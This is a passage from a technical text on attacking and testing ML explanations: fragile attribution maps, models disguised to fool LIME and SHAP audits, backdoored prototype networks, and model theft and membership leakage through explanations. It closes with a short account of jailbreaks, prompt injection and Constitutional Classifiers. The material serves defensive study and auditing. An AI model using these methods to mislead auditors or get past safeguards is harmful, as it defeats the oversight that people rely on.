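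A further control is to repeat the repair with explanation maps shuffled between images. If the shuffled maps work equally well, the gain came from the extra training rather than the explanations. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test, adding heavy noise to their guide maps, but didn't report the effect on robust accuracy. Clean accuracy on three unfamiliar datasets fell by between 1.3 and 5.6 points, so the maps did carry some useful information.

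## Checking whether an explanation can be trusted under attack

Engineers who use LIME to repair a network and analysts who read SHAP scores before closing a security alert both assume that the explanation describes the model correctly. An attacker may be able to alter an input so that the explanation changes while the prediction stays the same, or so that the prediction changes while the explanation still looks normal. A dishonest supplier can also build a model whose explanations make it look acceptable. These failures have different causes, and a test for one can miss the others.

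### Different explanations for the same prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* that changes to an image too small to notice can greatly alter which pixels its attribution map highlights, while the network keeps the same label. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) made the maps match a pattern they chose while the network's output stayed almost constant.

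They explain the cause geometrically. All the inputs that produce the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient at any point is at rightangles to it. An attacker can move an input along the surface without changing the output, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. A move of 0.05 along a circular contour turns the gradient by 0.3 degrees if the radius is 10, and by 29 degrees if the radius is 0.1.

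A score with two inputs shows what this does to a map. Suppose the score is

x₁ + 0.01 · sin(200x₂).

The second term never shifts the score by more than 0.01, but its slope, 2 · cos(200x₂), swings between 2 and −2. At x₂ = 0, the score's slope is 2 for x₂ and 1 for x₁, so a gradient map ranks x₂ as more important. Raising x₂ by two brightness levels (2/255) raises the score by only 0.01, but it brings the slope for x₂ down almost to zero, and the map then shows only x₁. Both maps are calculated correctly, but a gradient describes only an infinitely small change, and here it is a poor guide to a change of even two levels.

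Smoothing reduces the problem. One way is to average the gradient over many slightly noised copies of the input. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 (about 2.5 levels) shrinks the swing in the slope of x₂ from 2 to 0.27, so x₁ always ranks first. Dombrowski and colleagues also proposed computing the explanation on a copy of the network in which softplus units replace the ReLUs. Softplus has nearly the same shape as a ReLU but a rounded corner:

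softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β.

As z goes from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with β = 10 rises only from 0.475 to 0.525. Using softplus takes one pass through the copy, whereas averaging takes one pass for each noised input.

Neither remedy makes the prediction more robust. The softplus copy also differs slightly from the deployed network, and the difference grows as β gets smaller. Ross and Doshi-Velez's warning that averaging can hide a real sensitivity applies to both remedies.

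### Explanation drift in security classifiers

Many security products use ensembles of decision trees, which have no useful gradients, but an attack can still change their explanations. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested two kinds of ensemble, random forests and XGBoost, on phishing and network-traffic data. A random forest averages separately trained trees, while XGBoost adds up many small trees, each correcting the ones before it. The study explained both with a version of SHAP that computes exact scores for trees, so random sampling can't account for the changes it found.

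They measured drift, the average change in a feature's SHAP score after an attack, at budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Their stability index is

1 − the average over all budgets of (drift at that budget / drift at the largest budget).

In the table, accuracy is an average over the same budgets. The two index columns also use ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by making small changes to the input and measuring how the model's loss changes.

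| Dataset | XGBoost accuracy, ZOO | XGBoost accuracy, Square Attack | Stability index, XGBoost | Stability index, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs | 98.0% | 36.2% | 0.111 | 0.287 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network intrusion) | 88.6% | 29.9% | 0.068 | 0.142 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 97.3% | 46.0% | 0.159 | 0.214 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 99.7% | 43.8% | 0.056 | 0.140 |

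ZOO mostly fails against XGBoost because the output of a tree ensemble changes in steps. A small change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged, so the estimated gradient is zero and the attack moves in an effectively random direction. The explanations still changed, because individual trees can change their contributions while the total stays on the same side of the decision boundary. If near-random changes to the input can alter explanations, ordinary measurement noise might too.

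The index is easy to misread because it compares each model only with itself. A model scores 0.5 if its explanations drift steadily as the budget grows, however large the drift, and close to zero if they shift slightly at the smallest budget and then stop changing. Rajhans and Khawarev used ten budgets including zero, so a model whose drift is complete at the smallest non-zero budget scores 1/18, or 0.056. XGBoost got this score on HIKARI-2021. Its explanations apparently stopped drifting after a change of 0.033 standard deviations, but the index doesn't show how far they had drifted.

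The comparison between the two ensembles is also unreliable. When Rajhans and Khawarev repeated it on HIKARI-2021 with Square Attack, XGBoost scored 0.176 and the random forest 0.093, even though XGBoost's SHAP scores had moved about ten times as far. That factor of ten isn't reliable either, because the two sets of SHAP scores are in different units, log-odds and probabilities. Across five random seeds, the random forest had the higher index under ZOO every time on UNSW-NB15 but only three times on NF-ToN-IoT. The study is good evidence that a model's explanation can change while its predicted label stays the same, but much weaker evidence that random forests are the safer choice.

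### A wrong prediction with a plausible explanation

Some operators use explanations to catch attacks, which works only if attacks disturb the explanation. For example, if a heart monitor raises an alarm and the explanation highlights an odd stretch of the recording, a doctor may suspect a fault.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, tested the assumption on classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings. Their attacker knows both the classifier and the explanation method, and may change each value by up to 10% of the recording's range. The attacker tries to make the classifier give a particular wrong label while the explanation still points to the right part of the recording. The researchers compared this joint attack with PGD, which ignores the explanation, and with random changes.

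The table gives results for TIMEX++, an explanation method for time series. Success is the share of attacks that produced the wrong label the attacker chose. Match measures how well the explanation picks out the reference region, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | PGD: success | PGD: match | Joint attack: success | Joint attack: match | Random changes: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (synthetic) | 84.6% | 0.258 | 84.8% | 0.845 | 0.786 |
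| SeqComb-UV (synthetic) | 50.2% | 0.465 | 56.8% | 0.577 | 0.471 |
| SeqComb-MV (synthetic) | 74.5% | 0.484 | 78.9% | 0.661 | 0.452 |
| ECG (heart recordings) | 94.6% | 0.639 | 95.1% | 0.713 | 0.636 |

On LowVar, an auditor who checked explanations would probably notice PGD, because its explanations match the reference far less closely than those for randomly changed recordings. The joint attack gets past that check and is no less successful. On the other three datasets, the check would hardly help even against PGD, whose explanations match about as closely as those for randomly changed recordings. The joint attack's explanations match more closely than those for randomly changed recordings on all four datasets, so an auditor who trusted the closer match would tend to trust the attacked recording.

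PGD scatters the explanation on LowVar because it changes every time step slightly. Wang and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, a single PGD step adds importance outside the reference region in proportion to the number of values there. An attacker who also controls the explanation can avoid this scattering.

An attribution map shows where the influential values are, but not how the model used them. A classifier can respond mainly to the correct heartbeat and still misclassify it. A map highlighting that heartbeat would be accurate, but it would not warn a doctor that the label is wrong.

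These experiments assume a strong attacker. A budget of 10% of the range is about three times the usual 8/255 for images, and few outsiders would know every detail of a hospital's classifier and explanation method. The results still show that a stable explanation does not prove that a prediction is robust.

### Models built to pass an inspection

In the attacks so far, the model's owner is honest and someone else tampers with the inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) considers a dishonest owner. The owner wants to use a model that discriminates by race, for example in bail decisions, but a regulator will inspect it with LIME or SHAP before deciding whether to approve it.

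LIME and SHAP query a model on altered copies of a record. LIME adds noise to the features, while SHAP keeps some and replaces the rest, so many of the copies are unrealistic. For a defendant aged 19 with one earlier arrest, a copy might keep the age but put the first arrest 25 years ago, which is impossible. A model that can detect such copies can give harmless answers for them while discriminating against real people. The explanation then describes the harmless behaviour, because it is based almost entirely on those answers.

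Slack and colleagues tested this on three datasets, including COMPAS, a collection of criminal records used to predict reoffending. LIME and SHAP correctly ranked race as the most important feature of an openly biased model. The disguised version made almost the same decisions about real people, but both methods shifted the importance to irrelevant features.

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results. The disguise depends on how well the model distinguishes real records from altered ones, measured by the F1 score (1 means no missed cases and no false alarms). LIME resisted the attack until the score reached about 0.75, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.5 but got worse gradually.

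Because the two methods fail at different points, Chauhan and colleagues combined them into SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They report that SHLIME detected the bias well at F1 scores up to about 0.75, and that its performance then declined more gradually than LIME's.

SHLIME is not yet a defence. The disguised models in the tests were built to recognise the altered records that LIME or SHAP produces, and none was built to defeat SHLIME. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also tested SHLIME on only one dataset.

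Multiplying the scores is a poor choice for this purpose anyway. If SHAP still gives race a score of 0.30 but the disguise has reduced LIME's score to 0, the product is 0 and SHAP's warning is lost. A regulator looking for hidden bias would do better to investigate whenever either method detects it. The product can also have the wrong sign, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

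The regulator can test the model better by comparing its decisions on real records of defendants of different races with otherwise similar histories. This would reveal the bias without any explanation method, because the owner gains nothing unless the model discriminates against real people. The regulator needs many real records that the owner hasn't chosen.

### Prototype networks and the car test

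Inherently interpretable models avoid the sampling problem because no one has to infer their workings from outside. A prototype network, for example, compares the input with stored examples as part of making its prediction. But the network compares lists of internal numbers, while the person reading the explanation compares pictures, and the two kinds of similarity can differ.

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced all the prototypes of a bird classifier called ProtoViT with pieces of car photographs, then briefly retrained it. They did the same with photographs of bird species that the classifier doesn't cover. The table gives accuracy on the bird test set for three versions of the classifier.

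| Version | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

Cars worked as well as other birds on the most accurate version. The altered DeiT-Small network classified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4.

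DeiT-Small has 2,000 prototypes, so its last layer receives 2,000 similarity scores for every photograph. That layer can separate bird species by their similarity to almost any varied set of images, much as a navigator can work out a ship's position from its distances to almost any set of landmarks. The prototypes don't have to mean anything to a person for this to work, so high accuracy is no evidence that they do.

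Anyone shown a picture of a whole car as the reason for "least auklet" would notice that something was wrong. The ordinary case is more worrying, because the prototypes are birds, the pairs look reasonable, and the reader takes the resemblance as the network's reason. A designer can easily check for this by repeating the experiment. If accuracy barely falls when unrelated images replace the prototypes, the pictures are only illustrations and shouldn't count as reasons.

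Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, trained to find malignant skin lesions or abnormal bone X-rays. This attack requires access to training, where the attacker trains the network to change its prediction whenever a small patch appears in a corner of the image. One version, which keeps the explanation close to the original, changed the prediction for 75% to 91% of images with the patch. Another version, which produces a different explanation that seems to support the new prediction, succeeded for 78% to 97%.

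Testing on clean images may not reveal the backdoor. The skin-lesion network that was easiest to attack was 87.6% accurate both before and after the second version of the attack, though some X-ray networks lost five or six percentage points. Looking through the prototypes doesn't help much either, because the images that illustrate them contain no patches. PIP-Net is also supposed to abstain when an input resembles none of its prototypes, but Baniecki and Biecek's medical networks never abstained when shown photographs of birds.

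### Concept models

Baniecki and Biecek expect models built on named concepts to be safer, because people label the concepts in advance and an attacker can't replace them with unrelated ones, such as cars. They didn't test this, and they knew of no published backdoor attack on such models.

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, measured how far a model's estimates of a bird's attributes have to move before it names a different species. The model estimates 312 of these attributes, called concepts, each between 0 and 1, and a linear classifier uses them to choose among 15 species. For an ordinary concept model, the average L2 distance was 0.46, or only 0.026 per concept if spread evenly. Small changes add up across concepts as they do across pixels, so the species could change while the list of concepts would look almost the same to a reader.

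Sridhar proposes a training penalty, SPECTRA, that increases this distance. The abstract reports a rise from 0.46 to over 4,200, with accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but these figures come from two different models.

| Penalty strength | Accuracy | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |

The model with a distance of about 4,250 is 10.6 points less accurate than the baseline. The model that stays within about two points of the baseline's accuracy has a distance of 14.3.

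The largest figure can't be a real distance, because two sets of 312 values between 0 and 1 are never more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. An attacker could always turn one bird's attributes into those of a bird that the model classifies differently with a change of at most 17.7. The error may come from the study's main attack formula, which requires exact score differences between the target species and all the others. Meeting that requirement can take a much larger change than an attacker needs, so the 14.3 may also be too high.

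Attackers change pixels rather than attributes. Sridhar proves that a successful attack must change the pixels by at least the attribute distance divided by L, the fastest rate at which the attributes can respond to the pixels. The study gives no value for L. If L were 100, a distance of 14.3 would guarantee resistance to pixel changes only up to an L2 norm of 0.14. The study shows example images on which the defended model kept its answer, but it reports no robust accuracy. Its evidence that ordinary concept models are fragile is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether SPECTRA fixes them.

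### XSEC, a self-explaining model for security data

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) adapts prototypes to tables of features, such as the length of a web address or the number of packets in a connection. Its model, XSEC, learns ten prototypes per class, each with a mask that selects a few features. XSEC classifies an input by how closely the selected features match each prototype. The explanation adds up the masks of the best matches, weighted by similarity, so it uses the same quantities as the prediction.

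XSEC's accuracy averaged 97.3% over five security datasets, compared with 98.4% for an ordinary convolutional network. The average understates how much the gap matters on some datasets. On PDF malware, accuracy fell from 99.85% to 98.95%, or seven times as many errors. On phishing sites, the share of legitimate sites flagged as phishing rose from 3.1% to 7.1%. Doubling the number of prototypes raised accuracy on phishing sites from 93.85% to 95.3%, but the explanations then reflected the model's behaviour less well. XSEC is clearly faster than sampling methods such as LIME. It explained the PDF test files in 3.4 seconds, while LIME took 194 seconds, though a plain gradient map took only 0.7 seconds.

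The 100% stability reported for XSEC means that it gives the same explanation each time it runs on the same input. Most of the other methods in the comparison did too. Stability does not measure resistance to attacks, which Shreekumar and colleagues tested separately on the phishing data. PGD changed XSEC's prediction for 14.7% of inputs at a budget of 0.1 and 52.2% at 0.3. For ProtoPNet, an older prototype network, the figures were 38.2% and 84.2%. The tests used only gradient-based attacks, so gradient masking may account for some of XSEC's advantage.

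Shreekumar and colleagues also adapted the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues to change explanations while keeping the label. They measured the cosine similarity between the explanations before and after, where 1 means the same pattern of scores. It was 0.754 for XSEC and 0.131 for LIME. This comparison is less impressive because LIME's explanations vary even without an attack, while XSEC's can vary only a little. On this dataset, two LIME runs on the same input agreed on only 56% of the ten most important features. XSEC's masks are fixed after training, so if the explanation uses the best three of a class's ten prototypes, there are only 120 possible combinations of masks. An explanation made from so few parts is bound to look similar before and after an attack. Shreekumar and colleagues don't claim that XSEC would resist an attack designed specifically for it.

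### A test procedure

A team that wants to use explanations in decisions can test them much as it tests predictions. It should first decide which attacker it is defending against, because tests on altered inputs don't protect against a supplier who built the model to deceive.

1. **Rerun the method on unchanged inputs.** In the tests of Shreekumar and colleagues, two runs of LIME on PDF malware shared 11.6% of their ten most important features. Two random picks of ten from the dataset's 135 features would share 7.4% on average. If a method disagrees with itself this much, the team should use more samples or another method before testing any attack.

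2. **Perturb the inputs.** Start with random changes, then run one attack that tries to change the explanation but not the prediction, and another that tries to change the prediction but not the explanation. Use several budgets, including very small ones. Change only what a real attacker could change. Rajhans and Khawarev point out that byte and packet counts depend on each other, so altering them separately can produce traffic that couldn't exist.

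3. **Compare the explanations.** Record how many of the top ten features stay the same and how far the scores move in their original units. A relative index can hide a large change or exaggerate a tiny one.

4. **Use several methods that work differently.** LIME and SHAP both rely on unnatural records, so their agreement adds little. A gradient map or a removal test is more independent. In a removal test, the team replaces the highlighted features with values from similar real records and checks whether the prediction changes. Any disagreement between methods is a reason to investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence, since an attacker may have targeted all of them.

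5. **Check the model itself.** Compare its decisions on real records across the groups that matter. For a prototype network, swap in unrelated prototypes and measure the accuracy. Find out where the training data and the weights came from, because neither clean accuracy nor a look at the prototypes will reliably expose a backdoor.

6. **Set a threshold before looking at the results.** It should depend on what a misleading explanation would cost.

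Suppose a good explanation saves an analyst 10 minutes and a misleading one wastes five hours. Explanations then save time overall only if fewer than 10 in 310, or about 3.2%, are misleading. The team might count an explanation as misleading if an attack replaces more than three of its top ten features. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 3.2%, it would need to test 92 attacked cases and find no misleading explanations. This calculation assumes that real attacks are no stronger than the test attacks, but it is cautious in treating every input as attacked.

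Explanations that pass the test can help an analyst decide where to look first. The analyst shouldn't use them to confirm a prediction or overrule an alarm, because the time-series attacks produced wrong labels with better-looking explanations than random noise did. An odd explanation is still worth investigating. The team should repeat the test whenever it retrains or compresses the model, since either can change the explanations even if accuracy stays the same.

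## Deciding how much to disclose

An explanation that passes these tests describes the model accurately, which makes it useful to attackers too. They can use it to copy the model or to find out whose records are in the training data. An operator has to decide how much to explain and to whom, and whether to say anything about the defences.

### Copying a model from its gradients

A copied model saves a competitor the cost of building one. It also lets an attacker run white-box attacks such as PGD on the copy and then use the results against the original.

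Linear models are the easiest to copy. Their gradient is the list of weights, so a single gradient map reveals all of them. An attacker who sees only scores gets one equation per query and needs as many queries as there are input values, which is 784 for MNIST's 28-by-28-pixel digits.

If a service returns gradients, returning a probability f instead of a score hardly hides the model's weights. In logistic regression, the gradient for each pixel is its weight times f(1 − f), so if the service returns a probability of 0.8 and a gradient of 0.032 for some pixel, that pixel's weight is 0.032/0.16 = 0.2.

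Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended the attack to networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU units. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient changes only when a unit switches on or off. The attacker uses binary search along a line through the input space to find each change, then subtracts the gradients on either side to get that unit's weights. A few more queries determine the signs. The attack takes about h log h queries, regardless of how many inputs the network has. The proof requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so it doesn't cover hidden layers larger than the input.

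For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. Copying a small convolutional network on MNIST took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. On CIFAR-10, the same design took 100 instead of 10,000. Gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, and the reduction almost disappeared when the researchers used a ResNet-18 to copy VGG11.

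Withholding gradients slows copying but doesn't prevent it. An attacker can estimate a gradient from ordinary outputs by slightly changing the input values one at a time, which takes one query per value plus one for the original input. Rounding the outputs makes this harder. Smoothing the gradients made practically no difference in Milli and colleagues' experiments. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so averaging its gradients has no effect.

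### Copying with other explanations

Counterfactual explanations show an attacker where a model's decision boundary is. A counterfactual is a similar input that would have received a different answer, such as the same loan application with a higher income. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies, describes an attack that used 1,000 counterfactual queries to copy an income classifier, with about 93% agreement between the copy and the original. Another attack recovers decision trees exactly, but only if the service returns the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker chooses.

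LIME and SHAP explanations may help an attacker much less. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the components of an existing attack that uses them to copy classifiers of tabular data. Across six datasets and five types of model, using LIME or SHAP rankings to choose which features to vary worked no better overall than choosing them at random.

LIME also returns the edges of the bins it divides each feature into. Using these edges raised the agreement between copy and original by up to 41 percentage points on continuous features. By default, the edges are quartiles of the background data, so an attacker with a sample of incomes from a similar population can calculate nearly the same ones. In the tests, edges calculated this way worked about as well as LIME's. An improved attack that used no explanations did 7.0 points better than the original attack with LIME's edges.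 Magara and colleagues assume that the attacker has some similar data, sees probabilities and knows the type of model, and they don't extend the result to neural networks.

Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing the same attacker with and without the explanation, keeping the other data and the number of queries fixed. This is a better test than showing that an attack with explanations succeeds. Many published attacks also change the search method or add data, so their gains can't all be attributed to the explanation.

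### Revealing people's data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that a patient's record was in the set reveals their diagnosis.

Gradients can reveal whether a record was in the training data because models tend to be more confident on records they were trained on. In logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to f(1 − f), where f is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.24 at a probability of 0.6 but only 0.0099 at 0.99, so the gradient is about 24 times smaller for the more confident prediction. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) used this pattern to infer membership, classifying a record as a member if its gradient scores varied little across features.

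The attack worked on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, where the models had overfitted. The Texas model was 98% accurate on its training data and 52% on new data. The attack did no better than guessing on census data, where both accuracies were 85%. It also failed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, despite heavy overfitting, because gradients vary so much between images. Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that the explanation improved the attack when the attacker also knew the model's loss on each record.

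Their attacks also failed on LIME and smoothed gradients, and they conjectured that such methods don't leak membership. A later attack described by Oksuz and colleagues makes this doubtful. It alters the pixels that an explanation ranks as most or least important and records how the model's confidence falls. On CIFAR-100, with seven explanation methods including LIME and smoothed gradients, it identified between 2.2% and 3.7% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. Although it finds few members, at least 95% of the images it flags are members if members and non-members are equally common. A version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of this success.

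Explanations that display influential training records are riskier still because they reveal the records themselves. For some datasets, Shokri and colleagues used such explanations to reconstruct almost the whole training set. Unusual records influence training more, so members of minorities were especially likely to have their data exposed.

An explanation can also reveal the input it explains. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score equals its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose a credit model adds 2 points for every £1,000 of income, the average income is £40,000, and an applicant's SHAP score for income is 30. Anyone who sees that score and knows the model can work out that the applicant earns £55,000. This works even if the applicant wasn't in the training set, so protecting the training data doesn't prevent it.

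### Announcing a defence

Operators can also disclose facts about their defences. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) studies a very small disclosure, namely whether a model has been defended at all. The attacker in this study can't query the model before attacking it, so they make adversarial examples on a surrogate, a different model for the same task, and hope these also fool the target model.

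The study tested nine attacks across 181 models, of which 18 served as surrogates and the rest as targets. Most attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, defended models misclassified 12.28% of images without an attack, 15.68% under the VNI-FGSM attack with an undefended surrogate, and 29.47% under the same attack with a defended surrogate. The defended surrogate's robustness made little difference. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates, so they made defended models look safer than they were.

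If attackers benefit from matching, a defender might benefit from keeping them uncertain. The table gives the share of ImageNet images misclassified under the same attack.

| Attacker's surrogate | Defender's model: undefended | Defender's model: defended |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender has to announce its choice first, this becomes a Stackelberg game. The attacker then chooses a surrogate that matches the announced model, defended or undefended. The resulting error rate is 58.16% if the model is undefended and 36.41% if it is defended, so the defender does best by announcing a defended model.

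In a Nash game, neither side sees the other's choice. The defender can then use the undefended model at random for 21.53% of images. Both surrogates now cause the same error rate, because

0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01 = 0.2153 × 34.84 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 36.07.

At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the error rate is therefore 36.07%. Announcing the choice raises the defender's error rate by 0.34 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, announcing it makes no difference for this attack, because the defended model does better against either surrogate and the defender has no reason to choose between models at random.

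Fenaux and colleagues found that transparency reduced security in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose among all nine attacks, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. They take this as a sign that transparency can conflict with security, but the evidence is weak.

The payoffs include errors that the models make without any attack, and undefended models make fewer of those. If we count only the errors that the attack adds, the defended ImageNet model does better against either surrogate in the example, and announcing it does the defender no harm. When we recalculate all 18 combinations this way, disclosure still hurts the defender in four, by at most 0.27 points.

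The other is that the defender in their Stackelberg game can announce only a fixed choice. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player loses nothing by announcing its best random policy. If the defender published the 21.53% figure and kept only the random draw for each image secret, the attacker would still cause a 36.07% error rate with either surrogate.

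Real conflicts are often not zero-sum, as *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) notes for the security problems it studies. In such conflicts, announcing a strategy can help the defender. In one of Conitzer's examples, a player gets a payoff of 1 when both sides move at once, 2 by announcing a fixed choice and up to 2.5 by announcing a random policy. An attacker who must spend resources on each attempt might similarly give up after learning that a model is well defended.

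### The case for and against secrecy

Secrecy requires no extra computation, and attackers who know less about a system generally do worse. A fraudster who knows exactly how a bank scores payments can adjust a payment until it passes. Secrecy may also give defenders more time, because an attacker without access to the model's gradients needs more queries and might be noticed while making them.

The main objection is that this protection ends when the secret leaks, and the operator may not know that it has. On CIFAR-10, the defended models were about 84% accurate when the attacker used the wrong kind of surrogate and 71% when the attacker used the right kind. Against white-box attacks, the defended models in Bunzel's comparison averaged 53%. An operator who tests only against the wrong kind of surrogate could badly overestimate their robustness. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a system can have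 secrets, but they should be easy to replace. Changing a password takes seconds, while replacing a leaked model means training another, which may have many of the same weaknesses.

Attackers can also discover some secrets, such as whether a model is defended. Adversarial images made with VNI-FGSM on an undefended surrogate caused errors 85.55% of the time on undefended CIFAR-10 models and 15.68% of the time on defended ones. If errors are independent, an attacker who sends five such images and guesses "undefended" when at least three succeed will be right about 97% of the time. No practical query limit would be low enough to prevent this.

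Openness also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Because Croce and Hein had access to other developers' defended models, they could show that nearly all of them were less robust than reported. Publishing a flaw does inform attackers, and this is a bigger concern than in ordinary software, where a developer can often fix a flaw within days, because nobody has a comparable fix for adversarial examples. But an operator who knows a model's true robust accuracy can add human checks or decide not to deploy it. Researchers can also report a flaw privately and give the operator time to respond before publishing it.

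People affected by a decision may be entitled to an explanation regardless of its effect on security. If a lender refuses someone a loan because of a wrong income figure, the applicant can't correct the mistake without knowing that income mattered. Shokri and colleagues ask whether explanation and privacy inevitably conflict, and they warn that minorities may have to choose between exposed data and poor explanations. The conflict is often smaller than it looks, because the applicant needs to know which facts counted and what would change the outcome, and a full gradient conveys both poorly. The entitlement also depends on who is asking, since a malware author whose file is blocked has no comparable right to know which features led to its detection.

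### Graded disclosure

An operator can give different people different amounts of information. The table compares the main options.

| Option | What an attacker can still do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser explanations, such as the top three features without scores | Copy the model from its predictions | The size of each influence, which analysts may need |
| Noise, clipping or masking of scores | Average repeated answers | Some accuracy in every explanation |
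| Query limits | Use attacks that need few queries, or open many accounts | Convenience for honest heavy users |
| Restricted access to individual reports | Obtain reports that people share | Easy sharing with advisers |
| Differentially private training | Copy the model, or infer the input from its report | Accuracy, and often explanation quality |
| Full access for auditors, less for the public | Steal the material from an auditor | The public's ability to check the findings |

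Coarser explanations can remove a lot of information. A gradient for a 784-pixel image contains 25,088 bits at 32 bits per value, while naming the three most important pixels in order takes about 29 bits. Slightly distorting a full map is much less effective. In one test cited by Oksuz and colleagues, perturbing the explanations changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy of the model by at most 0.65 points.

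The evidence on membership leakage is more encouraging. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and found that noise, clipping and masking reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%. The explanations lost less than 3.3% of their usefulness on average. These reductions may not hold against every attacker. If the service adds fresh noise to each answer, averaging 100 answers to the same query reduces the noise tenfold. Reusing the same noise for repeated inputs prevents this, but an attacker can still vary the input slightly.

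If a service limits each account to 20 queries a day, an attacker with one account needs 40 days to collect the 784 scores that determine the linear MNIST model. With 40 accounts, the attack takes a day. If the service returns raw gradients, one query is enough, so the limit doesn't prevent the attack.

Differentially private training adds noise so that no single record can change the model much. This limits what the model's explanations can reveal about training records, as long as the explanation method doesn't use those records again. This training doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

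Auditors need more information than the public does, partly because a dishonest owner can build a model that produces misleading LIME and SHAP explanations. With the weights and suitable records, an auditor can run white-box attacks and check decisions directly. The public then has to trust the auditor's competence and independence. Using several auditors makes errors easier to catch, but it also creates more places from which the weights could be stolen.

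For a loan model, an operator might give each applicant the main reasons for the decision, give staff the full scores, and give auditors the weights. The operator can publish the threat model, the type of defence and the robust accuracy, as long as it measured that accuracy against an attacker who already has the weights. Before releasing anything more detailed, it should run the comparison that Oksuz and colleagues recommend to see how much the extra detail helps an attack.

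## Protecting a language-model service within limits on refusals and cost

People use chatbots to get detailed answers to open-ended questions, so an operator can't protect a chatbot by explaining less, as a lender can with a loan model. The operator instead needs safeguards that select which requests and replies to block.

Clean accuracy in a classifier corresponds to usefulness in a language-model service, which depends on how many ordinary tasks the system completes and how rarely it blocks harmless requests (false refusals). Robust accuracy corresponds to resistance to two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them while working for an innocent user.

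Neither attack has a perturbation budget. A jailbreaker can write anything that produces a useful answer, so there is no standard equivalent of AutoAttack or certified accuracy. Developers rely largely on red teaming, in which people attack the system, often for a cash prize.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe safeguards that Anthropic built for its Claude models. One classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads the reply. Both are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned (trained further) for this purpose. Their "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits school chemistry and forbids the production of restricted chemicals. The developer then trains the classifiers as follows:

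1. A language model writes example prompts and replies for every category on the list.
2. The developer multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreak methods.
3. The classifiers learn from the results, together with a large set of harmless conversations.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore start reading at once, but the system can't take back what it has already shown.

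The threshold sets the balance between security and usefulness. Anthropic gave a prototype a strict threshold, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. In a two-month test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking this prototype. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. None of them got the prototype to answer all ten test questions.

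Universal jailbreaks matter more than isolated successes because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker needs ten detailed answers and has an independent 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%, but a universal jailbreak removes this protection.

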